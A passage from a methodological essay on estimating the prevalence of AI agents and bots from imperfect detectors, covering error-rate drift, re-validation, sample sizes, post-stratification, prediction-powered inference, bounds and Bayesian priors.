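There is also evidence that specificity is more stable than sensitivity. When Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, human accounts still mostly received low bot scores, but bots no longer received high ones, so sensitivity fell more than specificity. Sensitivity has also varied widely in other tests. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) cites an evaluation in which the second version of Botometer caught 2.75% of the bots in one collection and 99.37% of those in another.

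Hays and colleagues also found differences among humans, although these were smaller than the differences among bots. A simple decision tree identified which of six datasets a human account came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.17 for guessing. The same method achieved 0.75 for spam bots from seven datasets. Even the smaller differences among humans may be enough to make a count inaccurate.

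As with training on disguised text, catching more bots can lower specificity. The new version of Botometer has a separate classifier for each kind of bot and gives most weight to the classifier with the highest confidence. This doubled the average share of bots caught across six test datasets, from 42% to 84%, and raised average precision from 52% to 64%. On a larger combined test, the share of bots caught rose from 77% to 86%, while precision stayed at 70%. Catching more bots at the same precision means flagging more humans, and the figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 35% to about 39%.

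Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that the new version performs better overall, but say the weaknesses in other languages and over time still apply. *Social Bots* (2023), a practical guide to Botometer, says the best solution for accounts unlike those in the training data is to label bots and humans in the setting under study, but that this is often not feasible.

### Moltbook, where agents are the expected class

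On Twitter, a false positive is a person whom the detector classifies as a bot. On Moltbook, every account is supposed to be an agent, but people can tell their agents what to post and when, and journalists found that a security flaw even let outsiders post directly as any agent. For a researcher counting autonomous agents, a false positive is therefore a human-directed account classified as autonomous. A text detector is little help in telling the two kinds of account apart, because a language model usually writes the posts for both.

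*The Moltbook Illusion* uses the timing of posts to judge whether an agent is acting autonomously or under human influence. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework with a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at set intervals of at least four hours to look at the platform and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which should make the gaps between its posts less regular. The paper measures regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. It treats values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

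Suppose an autonomous agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 8 hours between its posts. Its coefficient is below 0.5, so the method correctly labels it autonomous. If the agent instead skips posting at six heartbeats in a row, so that the last gap is 28 hours, the coefficient exceeds 1 and the method attributes the account to human influence. Conversely, a person who prompts an agent at about the same time every evening produces a coefficient near zero, and the method labels the account autonomous. The paper concedes that operators could imitate the heartbeat deliberately, but someone with a regular daily routine might do so by accident.

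Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, the method labelled 15.3% autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, and left 29.9% in between. It could not classify the other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, because they had posted too little. Extending the observation window from ten days to fourteen lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, because accounts whose timing had looked regular turned out to be irregular, but new accounts with regular timing raised it by almost as much.

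### The outage as a check

A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours at the start of February 2026. The restart invalidated every agent's login token, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. The paper uses this as a natural experiment. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. It concludes that people who were actively directing their agents noticed the outage and returned first, which would support the method.

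The same paper also gives a contradictory account of who returned first. From 3 to 6 February, the method labelled 47.9% of active accounts autonomous, up from 9.2% around the time of the outage. The paper's explanation is that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconnection and resumed before human operators did. If either outcome can count as confirmation, the check provides little support for the method.

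The outage may also have created some of the irregularity. Suppose an autonomous agent posts every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after it, with a 48-hour gap between. Its coefficient of variation is about 1.6, well inside the human-influenced range, although nobody directed it. If the calculation includes the outage, agents that resumed promptly could look human-directed merely because they posted both before and after it.

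Even without these problems, the check could only show that regular and irregular accounts differ on average. The paper has no accounts whose true status is known, so it cannot measure the method's sensitivity or specificity. The next table combines the observed 15.3% with invented error rates to show how much sensitivity and specificity matter.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Implied share of autonomous accounts |
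|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.3% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 10.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 41.2% |

The paper checked whether other signals supported the labels. Neither promotional language and similar markers in the posts nor the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts had a significant association with timing. The paper interprets this as evidence that the signals capture separate aspects of human influence, but the same result would appear if timing had little to do with human influence. Only labelled accounts could distinguish the two explanations, and the paper suggests obtaining them through controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents a person has prompted. The resulting error rates would apply to agents with a four-hour heartbeat, and both rates could be different on a platform whose agents wake at other intervals or respond to events.

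## How to re-validate a detector over time

Re-validation means measuring a detector's error rates again on current agents and current humans. A precise measurement can require thousands of labelled accounts, which would be expensive to repeat every month. It is cheaper to run a small test whenever something relevant changes, and a full one when the small test suggests the error rates have shifted or a fixed interval has passed. Researchers can also label a random sample of the accounts they are counting and estimate prevalence from those labels, without using error rates measured elsewhere.

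### When to test again

Nakajima and Mizuno advise researchers to decide when to re-validate by which model versions have appeared since the last validation, not by how much time has passed. In their study, sensitivity held up through most releases but collapsed at two. Releases are frequent, however. Twelve of the 23 versions in the study, which covered only three vendors, came out on ten different dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

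Other events can change the error rates too:

| Event | Rates that may change | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor releases a language model | Sensitivity | Agents that run on the new model |
| A developer changes an agent's software or default settings | Sensitivity | The agent under the old and the new settings |
| The platform changes its rules, features or user base | Both | Agents and humans on the changed platform |
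| The detector's developer updates it, or the researcher moves the threshold | Both | All agent types, including old ones, and humans |
| A fixed interval passes | Both | A new random sample of the platform |

Re-validating at a fixed interval is necessary because operators don't announce new disguises and people's writing changes gradually. A sensible interval is no longer than the periods the study compares. If a study compares quarters but tests its detector once a year, a difference between two quarters could come from a change in the detector's error.

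### Vocabulary distance as an early signal

Testing agents on every new model takes work, so Nakajima and Mizuno suggest using vocabulary distance, which tracked detection closely in their study, as a sign of which releases need attention. A researcher can calculate it soon after a release, because it requires only a sample of text from the new model and some from older ones. Its rank correlation with detection was −0.87 when the detector came from the older version of a pair and −0.80 when it came from the newer one, so the distance can also suggest which old models a new detector will miss.

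The correlation was weaker with the two alternative rewriting instructions (−0.66 and −0.73) than with the original instructions on the same number of abstracts (−0.81). The study also gives no distance above which a detector fails, and two collapses are too few to set one.

Vocabulary distance cannot show how many operators use the new model, whether they disguise its text, or whether human writing has changed. It is also irrelevant to detectors that use mouse movements, posting times or signatures in code. Even for text detectors, it is usually better to run some of the new model's text through the detector and count the flags, which measures sensitivity directly. Anyone with enough text to calculate the distance can do this. The distance is most useful when the detector charges by the word or when there are too many new models to test at once.

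### Where to find known agents and known humans

Researchers can run agents themselves, on the platform they study if it allows this, and leave them out of the count. No other source supplies agents on a new model within days of its release. Researchers should also run older models, because operators don't all switch at once and a detector update can reduce sensitivity to old models. Nakajima and Mizuno used fixed version identifiers and excluded names that always point to the latest model, so they knew which version had written each text. Researchers should also save the output, since vendors can withdraw old models.

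The bias of this source comes from the researchers' choices. Their instructions and tasks may differ from those of real operators, and they can't include disguises they don't know about. Vendors' terms can also lead researchers to leave out some models. Nakajima and Mizuno excluded Anthropic's Claude models given the company's requirements and their own plans for the output.

Testing a detector on real agents identified independently of it, for example through signatures or an operator's disclosure, avoids the need for artificial instructions. But open and careless operators are overrepresented among these agents, which tends to make measured sensitivity too high. The identification method can also miss an entire product. Horikawa and colleagues left OpenAI's Codex out of their study because their signature rules did not identify its commits.

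The human sample should come from the same period and platform as the count. Horikawa and colleagues advise comparing agent commits with human commits from the years in which agents were active, because human commits have changed too. The median human commit grew from 16 changed lines before language-model assistants to 21 in the agent period. To keep unsigned agents out of a recent sample, researchers can recruit volunteers, verify their identities and watch them write, but volunteers who know about the study may write more carefully than usual.

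A second detector can help check an older human sample. Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 webpages from before 2022. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 pages that their main detector had flagged, which supports treating those 1,593 flags as false positives. They also compared the two detectors on known AI text in languages other than English, where Pangram 4 caught 70.8% and the main detector caught 36.3%. Much of the text that the main detector missed was therefore detectable, so its lower rate reflected a weakness of that detector.

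A random sample of the target population contains agents and humans in their real proportions, including agents that nobody thought to test. This makes it the best source for the current mix, but someone has to work out which accounts are agents, and any mistakes bias the result. If agents are rare, the sample must also be large to include enough of them.

### How many agents and humans to test

For a 95% confidence interval, the usual formula for the number of known agents is

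number of agents = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin².

With a sensitivity near 0.90 and a margin of error of five percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 agents. If sensitivity is near 0.60, the same margin requires about 369. In a random sample where 5% of accounts are agents, a researcher has to label about 2,800 accounts to find 139 agents. At a prevalence of 1%, the number rises to 13,900.

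Specificity needs a narrower margin of error than sensitivity, because when agents are rare, errors in specificity distort the estimate far more. Measuring a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point takes about 1,825 human accounts. The random sample of 2,800 accounts would include about 2,660, which is more than enough.

These numbers hold only if the accounts are independent. If one script runs all 139 agents with the same instructions, the detector may catch all of them or miss all of them, so the instructions and tasks should vary as they do among real operators. The numbers also apply only to overall sensitivity. Estimating sensitivity to within five points for each of five agent types takes about 139 agents of each type, or 695 in total.

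A researcher needs far fewer agents to notice that the detection rate has collapsed. For example, they could run 20 agents on each new model and raise an alarm if the detector flags fewer than 15.

| True sensitivity | Expected flags out of 20 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18 | 1.1% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 19.6% |
| 0.70 | 14 | 58.4% |
| 0.30 | 6 | More than 99.9% |

The 20-agent test will rarely raise a false alarm if the detector's sensitivity is still 0.90, and it will almost always detect a fall to 0.30. But it misses a fall to 0.80 four times out of five, so it can't replace periodic full validation. It also can't provide a new sensitivity estimate precise enough for the Rogan-Gladen formula. If the detector flags 6 of the 20 agents, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 12% to 54%.

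### Estimating prevalence from fresh labels

A researcher with a labelled random sample of the target population can estimate prevalence without a detector. If 54 of 1,000 randomly chosen accounts are agents, the estimate is 5.4%. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) calls this gold-standard-only estimation, where "gold-standard" means the labels are correct. The method is valid when the researcher knows each account's chance of selection, but it is inefficient because it does not use the detector's results for all the other accounts.

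In *Counting bots better* (StatsChat, 2022), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley shows how to combine a classifier's labels with a hand-checked sample. In his example, a classifier of unknown quality labels 15,696,969 of Twitter's 217 million daily users as bots, or 7.2%. Reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 accounts by hand and find 54 bots. The classifier had flagged 74 of the 1,000, of which 50 were bots and 24 were not, and had missed four bots among the 926 it left unflagged.

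The next step is to estimate the share of bots separately among flagged and unflagged accounts, then weight each share by the size of its group in the whole population:

0.072 × 50/74 + 0.928 × 4/926 = 0.049 + 0.004 = 0.053.

This method, called post-stratification, gives an estimate of 5.3%, or about 11.5 million bots, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 6.2%. The hand-checked sample alone gives 5.4%, with an interval from 4.0% to 6.8%. Without the classifier, reviewers would have to check about 2,600 accounts to get the narrower interval.

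The advantage over a fixed correction becomes clear if the classifier starts missing most bots. Suppose the share of bots stays the same, but the classifier now catches only 16 of the 54 bots in the sample while still flagging 24 humans. It then flags 4.0% of all accounts.

| Method | Working classifier | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen formula with the old error rates | 5.2% | 1.6% |
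| Post-stratification with fresh labels | 5.3% (4.4–6.2%) | 5.4% (4.1–6.7%) |
| Hand-checked sample alone | 5.4% (4.0–6.8%) | 5.4% (4.0–6.8%) |

The fixed correction misses more than two thirds of the bots. The post-stratified estimate only becomes less precise, because the fresh labels show how many of the unflagged accounts are now bots.

Reviewers can use their time better by choosing accounts according to the classifier's verdict, as Lumley also mentions. If they check 500 flagged and 500 unflagged accounts, the margin in Lumley's example shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.6. Wu and Resnick recommend either sampling equally from every score range or using Neyman allocation, which takes more items from groups that are larger or have more varied labels. Here, Neyman allocation would select about 360 flagged and 640 unflagged accounts, which is hardly better than an equal split.

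A sample chosen this way has to be weighted to match the population, since it heavily overrepresents flagged accounts. It should also include many unflagged accounts, because newly missed agents are among them. With the working classifier, 500 unflagged accounts would contain only about two bots on average, so the usual confidence interval formula would be unreliable for that group.

For a study of interactions, reviewers can draw a random sample of pairs and label both accounts in each. If both accounts are agents in 10% of pairs, reviewers can estimate that share to within about 1.9 percentage points from 1,000 labelled pairs, even if the detector's errors cluster. They can also use the labels for the regression corrections that TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend, which require individually labelled items rather than summary error rates.

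### Prediction-powered inference

Post-stratification suits a detector with two verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a more general method that also works with scores and can estimate medians and regression coefficients. For prevalence, the formula is

estimate = average prediction in the whole population − average of (prediction − true label) in the labelled sample.

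The second average, which the paper calls the rectifier, measures how far off the predictions are. In Lumley's example, the classifier flagged 7.2% of all accounts. In the sample, it flagged 74 accounts when only 54 were bots, which is two percentage points too many. The estimate is 7.2% − 2.0% = 5.2%, with an interval from 4.2% to 6.3%.

This interval is wider than the one from post-stratification because the formula gives the classifier's predictions full weight before subtracting their average error. After the collapse, the formula gives 5.4% with an interval from 3.9% to 6.9%, which is wider than the interval the reviewers would have gotten by ignoring the classifier. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting the weight given to the predictions, from none to full. In Lumley's example, the best weight is about 0.67 with the working classifier and 0.36 after the collapse. With those weights,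 the estimates match those from post-stratification.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when there are few labels, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference beats using the labels alone only if predictions and true labels correlate strongly enough. This is because the method uses those labels to estimate how much weight to give the predictions, which adds error. The required correlation depends on the number of labels. Lumley writes that with post-stratification the classifier can only help, which is a good guide for large samples but doesn't always hold for this method.

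Sample-size planning should also allow for a weak detector. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of labels a study needs, which reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the predictions are uninformative. In Lumley's example, a margin of one percentage point takes about 750 labels with the working classifier, 1,770 after the collapse, and 1,960 without any classifier. A researcher who suspects that the detector has failed should plan for close to 1,960.

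The method makes no assumptions about the detector's quality, but the labels must be correct and the detector must not have been trained on the labelled accounts. In the basic version, those accounts must also be a random sample from the population whose prevalence the researcher wants to know. Reusing last year's labels breaks this sampling condition. The rectifier would then describe last year's errors, and the result would depend on transportability, just as a fixed correction does.

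### When reviewers cannot recognise agents

Human reviewers may miss the same agents as the detector. If they recognise only 70% of the bots in Lumley's example and make no other mistakes, the hand-checked sample would show 3.8% bots instead of 5.4%. Post-stratification and prediction-powered inference would reproduce this error, and their confidence intervals would not account for it.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Ordinary reviewers label the whole sample, and then an expert relabels a random part of it. Suppose the reviewers label 40 of 1,000 accounts as agents and 960 as human. The expert re-examines 20 of the 40 and confirms 18, which suggests that 36 of the 40 are agents. The expert also re-examines 240 of the 960 and finds five agents, which suggests 20 among the 960. The corrected prevalence is 56 in 1,000,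 or 5.6%, instead of 4.0%.

The expert may examine more of the cases on which reviewers disagree, but must have a known chance of examining each case on which they agree. Otherwise, nobody would discover the agents that fool all the reviewers. In experiments with simulated data and Wikipedia comments, Chew and Williams's full method had 10–17% less error than using the expert's labels alone, provided the ordinary reviewers' labels were informative.

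The remedy assumes that the expert's decisions are correct. Chew and Williams define the true label as the one their expert procedure would assign, and say that treating it as an objective fact requires a further assumption. This definition suits a judgement such as whether a comment is toxic, but whether software runs an account is a fact that an expert can get wrong. Experts therefore need better evidence than the profile and posts that reviewers saw, such as login records from the platform or an interview with the account's owner.

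Horikawa and colleagues describe a case that the available evidence could not settle. A contributor to an open-source media player proposed changes to 95 files, adding 8,770 lines, and the commits carried no agent signature. The maintainer closed the proposal as likely AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. Labeling such a case as either human or agent hides the uncertainty. If 54 of 1,000 sampled accounts are definitely agents and 30 remain unresolved, agents make up between 5.4% and 8.4% of the sample, before accounting for sampling error.

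Researchers can also test the reviewers by mixing their own agents into the accounts under review. If reviewers recognise 14 of 20 hidden agents, that 70% recognition rate applies only to the kinds of agents the researchers created. Agents that neither the reviewers nor the experts can recognise will still be missing from every estimate that uses their labels.

### What a detector for every model costs

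When re-validation shows that a detector has failed, the obvious response is to train it on the new agents while still covering the old ones. Nakajima and Mizuno tried several ways of covering all 23 of their model versions. In one, which they call the union, they ran a specialised detector for each version and flagged an abstract if any detector flagged it. In another, they trained a single pooled detector on text from all the versions.

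| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed | Median share caught, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union, a separate threshold for each detector | 11.9% | 1.4% | 100.0% |
| Union, one threshold for the whole screen | 1.1% | 16.4% | 99.3% |
| Pooled detector | 0.8% | 33.8% | 97.2% |

Each specialised detector flags about 1% of human abstracts, but they don't all flag the same ones, so false positives accumulate in their union, which flags an abstract if any detector does. If the detectors' errors were independent, the union would flag about 21% of human abstracts. A researcher who assumed a false positive rate of 1% for the union would attribute about 11% of an entirely human-written collection to AI. Setting one threshold for the whole union removes most of these false positives, but the union then misses about one in six rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the newest model.

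A moderator would probably reject the first version of the union because it wrongly flags one human in eight. But it has an advantage for estimating a share, because its sensitivity was at least 98.6% for every version and so hardly depends on which models people use. The pooled detector's sensitivity ranged from 66.2% to 100%, so correcting its count requires knowing the agent mix. Correcting the union's count instead requires an accurate false positive rate, which researchers can measure only on current humans. Neither detector removes the need for re-validation when another model appears. Before it included the detector for Muse-Glimmer, the union missed 17.8% of that model's rewrites.

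More training data did not solve the pooled detector's problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained it on all the rewrites instead of one per abstract, it missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites on average, and between 10.7% and 74.7% depending on how they split the data. Of the 230 detectors they trained this way with different numbers of versions, 22 typically missed more than half of the rewrites even from models in their training data. Those 22 flagged human abstracts at about the same rate as the others, so testing on human abstracts alone would not have revealed the problem. Each retrained detector therefore needs its own test on known agents, even if the same training method worked last time.

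### Keeping a time series comparable

A detector update can improve accuracy and still create a false jump in a time series. Commercial detectors can change often. Copyscape's *Release Notes* list four new versions of its AI detector between 14 July and 14 October 2025. Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 on 13 May, replaced it with 3.3.1 two days later, and released 3.3.2 on 18 May. The last update changed fewer than 3% of predictions, but if those changes all went in the same direction, they could raise an apparent prevalence from 5% to almost 8%.

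The purpose of a detector update indicates which parts of a series it may affect. According to Pangram's *Model card* (2026), version 3.3 catches more text from the newest models, more disguised text and more long AI texts, and has fewer false positives on text by non-native English writers. It also rescales the scores, so a threshold chosen for an earlier version may not mean the same thing.

A detector update can change a count even when the underlying model stays the same. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used Pangram 3.3 to divide each book's chapters into segments, and classed a book as having substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than 25% of its segments. Version 3.3.1 uses the same model but segments documents of over 450 words differently, which could change whether a book exceeds the 25% threshold.

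Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, soon after Nakajima and Mizuno finished testing it. Anyone using it for a monthly count could no longer apply it to new texts in October. Adding figures from version 4 to the old series would mix real changes with changes in the detector.

The remedy is to archive the original text, session recordings or code and score them again with the new version, which cannot work from flags alone. The archive should also contain the old scores, the verdicts in their original wording and the detector version that produced each one. Pangram's *Inference API* returns a version identifier with every result, so recording the version is easy to automate. The original wording matters because labels also change between versions. Version 3, according to Pangram's guide, adds categories for light and heavy AI assistance.

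While both versions of a detector are available, researchers should run them on the same random sample of posts. Suppose the old version flags 12% of September's posts and the new one flags 15% of the same posts. If the new version then flags 16% of October's posts, only one point of the apparent four-point rise comes from a change in the posts. The three-point difference between versions was measured on September's mix of agents and humans, so researchers shouldn't add it to the figures for every earlier month. Instead, they need to run the new version on each month's archived posts.

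Error rates still differ from month to month after every month is re-scored with the same detector. Researchers need to test the new version on saved output from older models and correct each month's results using the error rates for that month's agents. Labels from the original months should stay in the archive. They remain valid because changing the detector does not change an account's status in September.

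Re-scoring a large archive can be expensive, but a random sample from each period is often enough. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* gives a price of $0.05 per 100 words for version 4, two to ten times the previous price, so 10,000 posts of 100 words would cost $500 and 1,000 novels of 80,000 words would cost $40,000. Because of this price, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on a random sample of 670 pages from each of 30 collections, with at most 750 words per page.

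An open detector that researchers can store and run themselves avoids forced retirement, but it may be less accurate than a commercial one.

### What to report

Readers can only judge or repeat a correction if they know how the researcher validated the detector. *Automated Content Misclassification Causes Bias in Regression. Can We Fix It?* found that many of the 48 studies in TeBlunthuis and colleagues' review did not report how they had chosen their test data or how large it was. It concludes that such gaps make it nearly impossible for others to correct the results later. A useful report would include:

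- the dates on which the researchers collected the items, ran the detector and assigned the labels;
- the detector's version and threshold, and the exact definition of an agent;
- the language model, software version, settings and disguise, if any, of each type of known agent;
- the source of the known humans, and how the researchers verified them;
- the number of agents and humans tested, and how many of each the detector flagged, separately for each type;
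- the method of drawing the random sample, including unequal chances of selection;
- the number of cases that reviewers disagreed on or could not resolve.

Counts are more useful than percentages because they show how certain each rate is and let others reweight the agent types for a different mix. For example, Nakajima and Mizuno report that Pangram 3.3.2 labelled 319 of 400 Muse-Glimmer rewrites and 26 of 400 GPT-5 rewrites as fully human-written. A researcher who believes that GPT-5 wrote three quarters of the AI text in a similar collection and Muse-Glimmer wrote the rest can calculate a sensitivity of about 75% from those counts, which would not be possible from a single average over all 23 versions.

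## What can be estimated when current error rates are unknown

Researchers need current labelled accounts to re-validate a detector, and sometimes they have none. In that case, they can report a range instead of a single estimate, describe the error rates with probability distributions, or adapt the detector to current text without labels. Each option relies on an assumption in place of the missing labels.

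### Ranges instead of a single estimate

Suppose the detector in the running example flags 16% of accounts and its specificity is still 0.95, but nobody knows its current sensitivity. The Rogan-Gladen formula becomes

prevalence = (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) / (sensitivity + 0.95 − 1) = 0.11 / (sensitivity − 0.05).

| Sensitivity | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 11.6% |
| 0.90 | 12.9% |
| 0.60 | 20.0% |
| 0.30 | 44.0% |
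| 0.16 | 100% |

A researcher who is sure that sensitivity lies between 0.30 and 0.90 can report a prevalence between 12.9% and 44%. Without that assumption, any prevalence from 11.6% to 100% fits the data. Sensitivity can't be below 0.16, because the detector would then flag less than the observed 16% of accounts even if they all belonged to agents.

The lower limit holds for any sensitivity. Humans can account for at most 5 of the 16 percentage points, so at least 11 must come from agents. The exact minimum is slightly higher because the population includes agents, which leaves fewer humans to flag by mistake. Counts of signed commits are lower bounds for the same reason, provided that few signatures are false. The flags don't limit how many agents the detector could have missed, so a useful upper limit requires an assumption about sensitivity.

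If specificity has also changed, the lower limit can fail. With a sensitivity of 1, the formula gives

minimum prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / specificity.

The minimum falls from 11.6% to 6.7% if specificity is really 0.90, and to zero if it is 0.84, because false positives on humans could then account for all the flags. If specificity could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.98, and sensitivity anywhere from 0.30 to 0.90, the estimate ranges from 7.5% (lowest specificity, highest sensitivity) to 50% (highest specificity, lowest sensitivity).

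Manski and Molinari (2020) faced a similar problem early in the pandemic in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. They easily found a lower limit by assuming that positive tests were always right. The upper limit was harder because very few people had been tested and some negative results were wrong. They assumed that between 10% and 40% of people with negative results were infected, and that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones. This put the share of people infected by 6 April 2020 between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois and between 0.8% and 64.5% in New York. They think such ranges are more informative than single estimates that rest on assumptions nobody can justify.

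Some of that width came from how they stated their assumptions. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, notes that if up to 40% of negative results may be wrong, the upper limit on prevalence cannot fall below 40%, whatever the data. If 10% of tests are positive, the same assumption implies a sensitivity between 0.22 and 0.53, which he considers far too low to be plausible. He recommends putting a range on sensitivity instead, and uses 0.70 to 0.95. His advice also suits agent detectors, because a researcher who assumes that 5% to 20% of unflagged accounts are agents will find agents even on a platform that has none.

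Accounts that the detector cannot score widen the range further. Suppose only 60% of accounts have posted enough for the detector to classify them, and the range of 12.9% to 44% applies to those. If nothing is known about the rest, overall prevalence is between 7.8% and 66.4%. An assumption like Manski and Molinari's, that agents are no more common among unscored accounts than among scored ones, lowers the upper limit to 44%. That assumption would be wrong if many agents run new accounts with few posts.

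The range for sensitivity also needs a justification. If it includes the 3.8% that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Muse-Glimmer, the upper limit on prevalence is 100%. An assumption about the agent mix can narrow the sensitivity range. If at most half of the agents use a model that the detector misses completely, and the detector catches 90% of the others, sensitivity is at least 45% and prevalence is at most 27.5%. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows how to derive ranges for sensitivity and specificity from validation labels that may be wrong, and then a range for prevalence.

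### A detector that flags nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a case in which correction fails completely. They studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate was supposed to fail test conversations in which the agent made mistakes. The gate detects defects rather than agents, but the same formula applies to its counts. The gate failed none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

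When a detector flags nothing, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is specificity minus one, so the corrected estimate is zero or negative for any detector that does better than chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing gives no information about the true rate.

Their conclusion is right for this gate, because it could not respond to most of the defects. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not answer or broke a fixed rule. A language model that judged the conversations noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 of them, but the gate did not use its notes. The gate's sensitivity to these defects was effectively zero, so any defect rate would have produced the same result.

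Zero flags would be informative if the detector's sensitivity had a known minimum. If a detector catches at least 20% of agents and flags none of 100 randomly chosen accounts, the share of all accounts it would flag is below about 3.7% with 95% confidence, so prevalence is below about 19%. Researchers should therefore run the detector on a few known agents before they interpret a count of zero. Khosravani and Mockus, for instance, found no commits signed by Cursor even though the tool was in use.

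The same study shows why error rates measured on one unit can't correct counts of another. In an earlier batch, the gate caught two of nine patterns (mistakes that recur across conversations), a sensitivity of about 0.2. Zhang and colleagues put that sensitivity into the formula and found that a flagged share of 10% would imply a true defect rate of 29% to 56%, depending on specificity. They present this only as an illustration, because the 0.2 was measured on patterns, while the flagged share counts single turns of a conversation.

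A detector's chance of catching a pattern at least once can be much higher than its chance of catching each occurrence. If a pattern occurs in 20 turns and a detector catches each occurrence with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, it has an 88% chance of catching the pattern at least once. Suppose this detector flags 2% of turns and makes no false positives. The true rate is 20% (2% divided by 0.10), but dividing by 0.88 gives 2.3%. Similarly, a search that finds nine of ten botnets may miss most of the accounts if the tenth botnet is the largest.

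### Probability distributions for the error rates

A range doesn't show which of the values inside it are more likely. Someone who thinks a sensitivity of 0.80 is more likely than 0.30 can express this with a prior, a probability distribution for their beliefs before seeing the data. Bayesian statistics then combines the prior with the data.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, applied this approach to an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, where 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. The survey's researchers first reported a prevalence between 2.5% and 4.2%, after adjusting for differences between their sample and the population. Gelman and Carpenter accounted for the uncertainty in the validation data, in which the test was negative for 399 of 401 uninfected people and positive for 103 of 122 infected people.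 Without the population adjustment, their 95% interval for prevalence was 0% to 1.8%.

They then allowed the error rates to differ between studies, using 13 validation studies of specificity and three of sensitivity. The model had to estimate how much the rates vary from study to study, and three studies say little about that. The result depended heavily on the prior for this variation:

| Prior for variation between studies | Median prevalence | 95% interval |
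|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.6% | 0% to 16% |
| Stronger | 1.6% | 0.1% to 2.1% |

Only 1.5% of people tested positive, but a prevalence of 16% was still possible under the weak prior because the test's sensitivity could have been as low as 0.065. Gelman and Carpenter preferred the stronger prior because they did not believe that sensitivity varied so much. They argue that other methods also depend on such judgements, which often go unstated.

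That judgement would be hard to defend for AI text detectors. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, they stayed sensitive to most new models, but their sensitivity collapsed on two. A prior with two peaks, one for a detector that still works and one for a detector whose sensitivity has collapsed, would fit these results better than a prior centred on a single typical value.

But the flags may not show which peak is right, because the answer can depend on the prior for prevalence. Suppose a researcher gives a 90% probability to a sensitivity of 0.90 and a 10% probability to a collapse to 0.30. The detector again flags 16% of a large sample, with a specificity of 0.95, so prevalence is about 12.9% if sensitivity is 0.90 and about 44% if it is 0.30. If the researcher's prior treats every prevalence from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the probability of a collapse rises from 10% to 27%, because a detector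 with a sensitivity of 0.90 would usually have flagged many more accounts. If the prior rules out any prevalence above 20%, the probability of a collapse falls to practically zero, because a detector with a sensitivity of 0.30 would then flag at most 10% of accounts.

A second detector does not solve the problem by itself. Two detectors have four unknown error rates, and prevalence is a fifth unknown, but their combined verdicts supply only three independent frequencies. *Estimating the number of probable new SARS-CoV-2 infections among tested subjects* makes the same point about two tests for infection. Its model therefore adds prior information, sets the specificity of one test to 100%, and assumes that the tests err independently. Independent errors are unlikely for two text detectors trained on the same generation of models.

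### Error rates that change over time

A model can account for uncertainty about error rates and still assume that they stay constant. *Ethnoracial Disparities in SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence in a Large Cohort of Individuals* estimates the share of people with antibodies for each week of a nine-month study, and accounts for uncertainty in the test's sensitivity and specificity. But those rates come from a single laboratory validation. If sensitivity had fallen during the study, the estimated prevalence could have changed even if the true prevalence had not.

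A model can let sensitivity vary as well, but flagged counts alone cannot separate the two changes. Suppose specificity stays at 0.95 while the flagged share rises from 10% to 15%. Each of these histories fits exactly:

| History | Sensitivity, start | Sensitivity, end | Prevalence, start | Prevalence, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence doubles | 0.55 | 0.55 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Prevalence stays the same | 0.45 | 0.85 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
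| Prevalence falls | 0.30 | 0.90 | 20.0% | 11.8% |

The prior determines how much of a rise in detections is attributed to prevalence and how much to sensitivity. If the researcher assumes that sensitivity changes slowly, most of the rise will appear as higher prevalence. Under the same assumption, a sudden collapse in sensitivity would look like a fall in the number of agents.

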